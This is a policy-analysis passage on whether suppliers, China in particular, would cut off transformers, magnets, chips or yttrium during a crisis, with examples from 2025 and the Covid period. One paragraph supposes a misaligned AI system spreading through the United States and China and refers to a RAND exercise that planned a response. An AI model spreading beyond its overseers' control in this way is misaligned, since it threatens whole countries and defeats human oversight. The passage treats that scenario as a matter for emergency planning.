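Wood Mackenzie expects the order to worsen the transformer shortage, mainly for data-centre owners, who have turned to Chinese suppliers to avoid long waits. The main risk with Chinese transformers that have no electronics is to supply, so a government could reasonably allow them, keep a few spares and ban only the parts that connect to a network.

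### Whether a supplier would cut off parts in an AI emergency

Withholding supplies also hurts the seller. Gros argues that a full embargo would push Western manufacturers to find other suppliers or redesign their products, so he expects China to license most civilian exports and keep a full embargo as a threat. In 2025, most supplies of magnets and Nexperia chips began to recover within about two months of being cut off, which fits this view.

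Yttrium does not fit it so well. China has kept shipments to Japan close to zero for most of a year. At the Chinese price, the whole year's trade is worth about $11 million, which China can easily afford to lose. A seller loses substantial revenue by embargoing cars or magnets, but almost none by embargoing a cheap material that a customer's factories need.

A misaligned AI system would probably threaten the supplier's country too, which is why the players in the RAND exercise wanted China's help against one. Neither the United States nor China would gain much from withholding parts from the other while the system spread through both countries. But that argument applies only once both governments accept that the system belongs to neither of them. Until then, each might see the other's shortages as an opportunity, and the players also asked for ways to deter states from exploiting the crisis.

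Even a friendly supplier might stop exporting parts because it needs them itself. In April 2020 the World Trade Organization counted 80 countries and customs territories that had restricted exports of masks, ventilators and other goods because of Covid-19, and most of them had no dispute with the countries they supplied.
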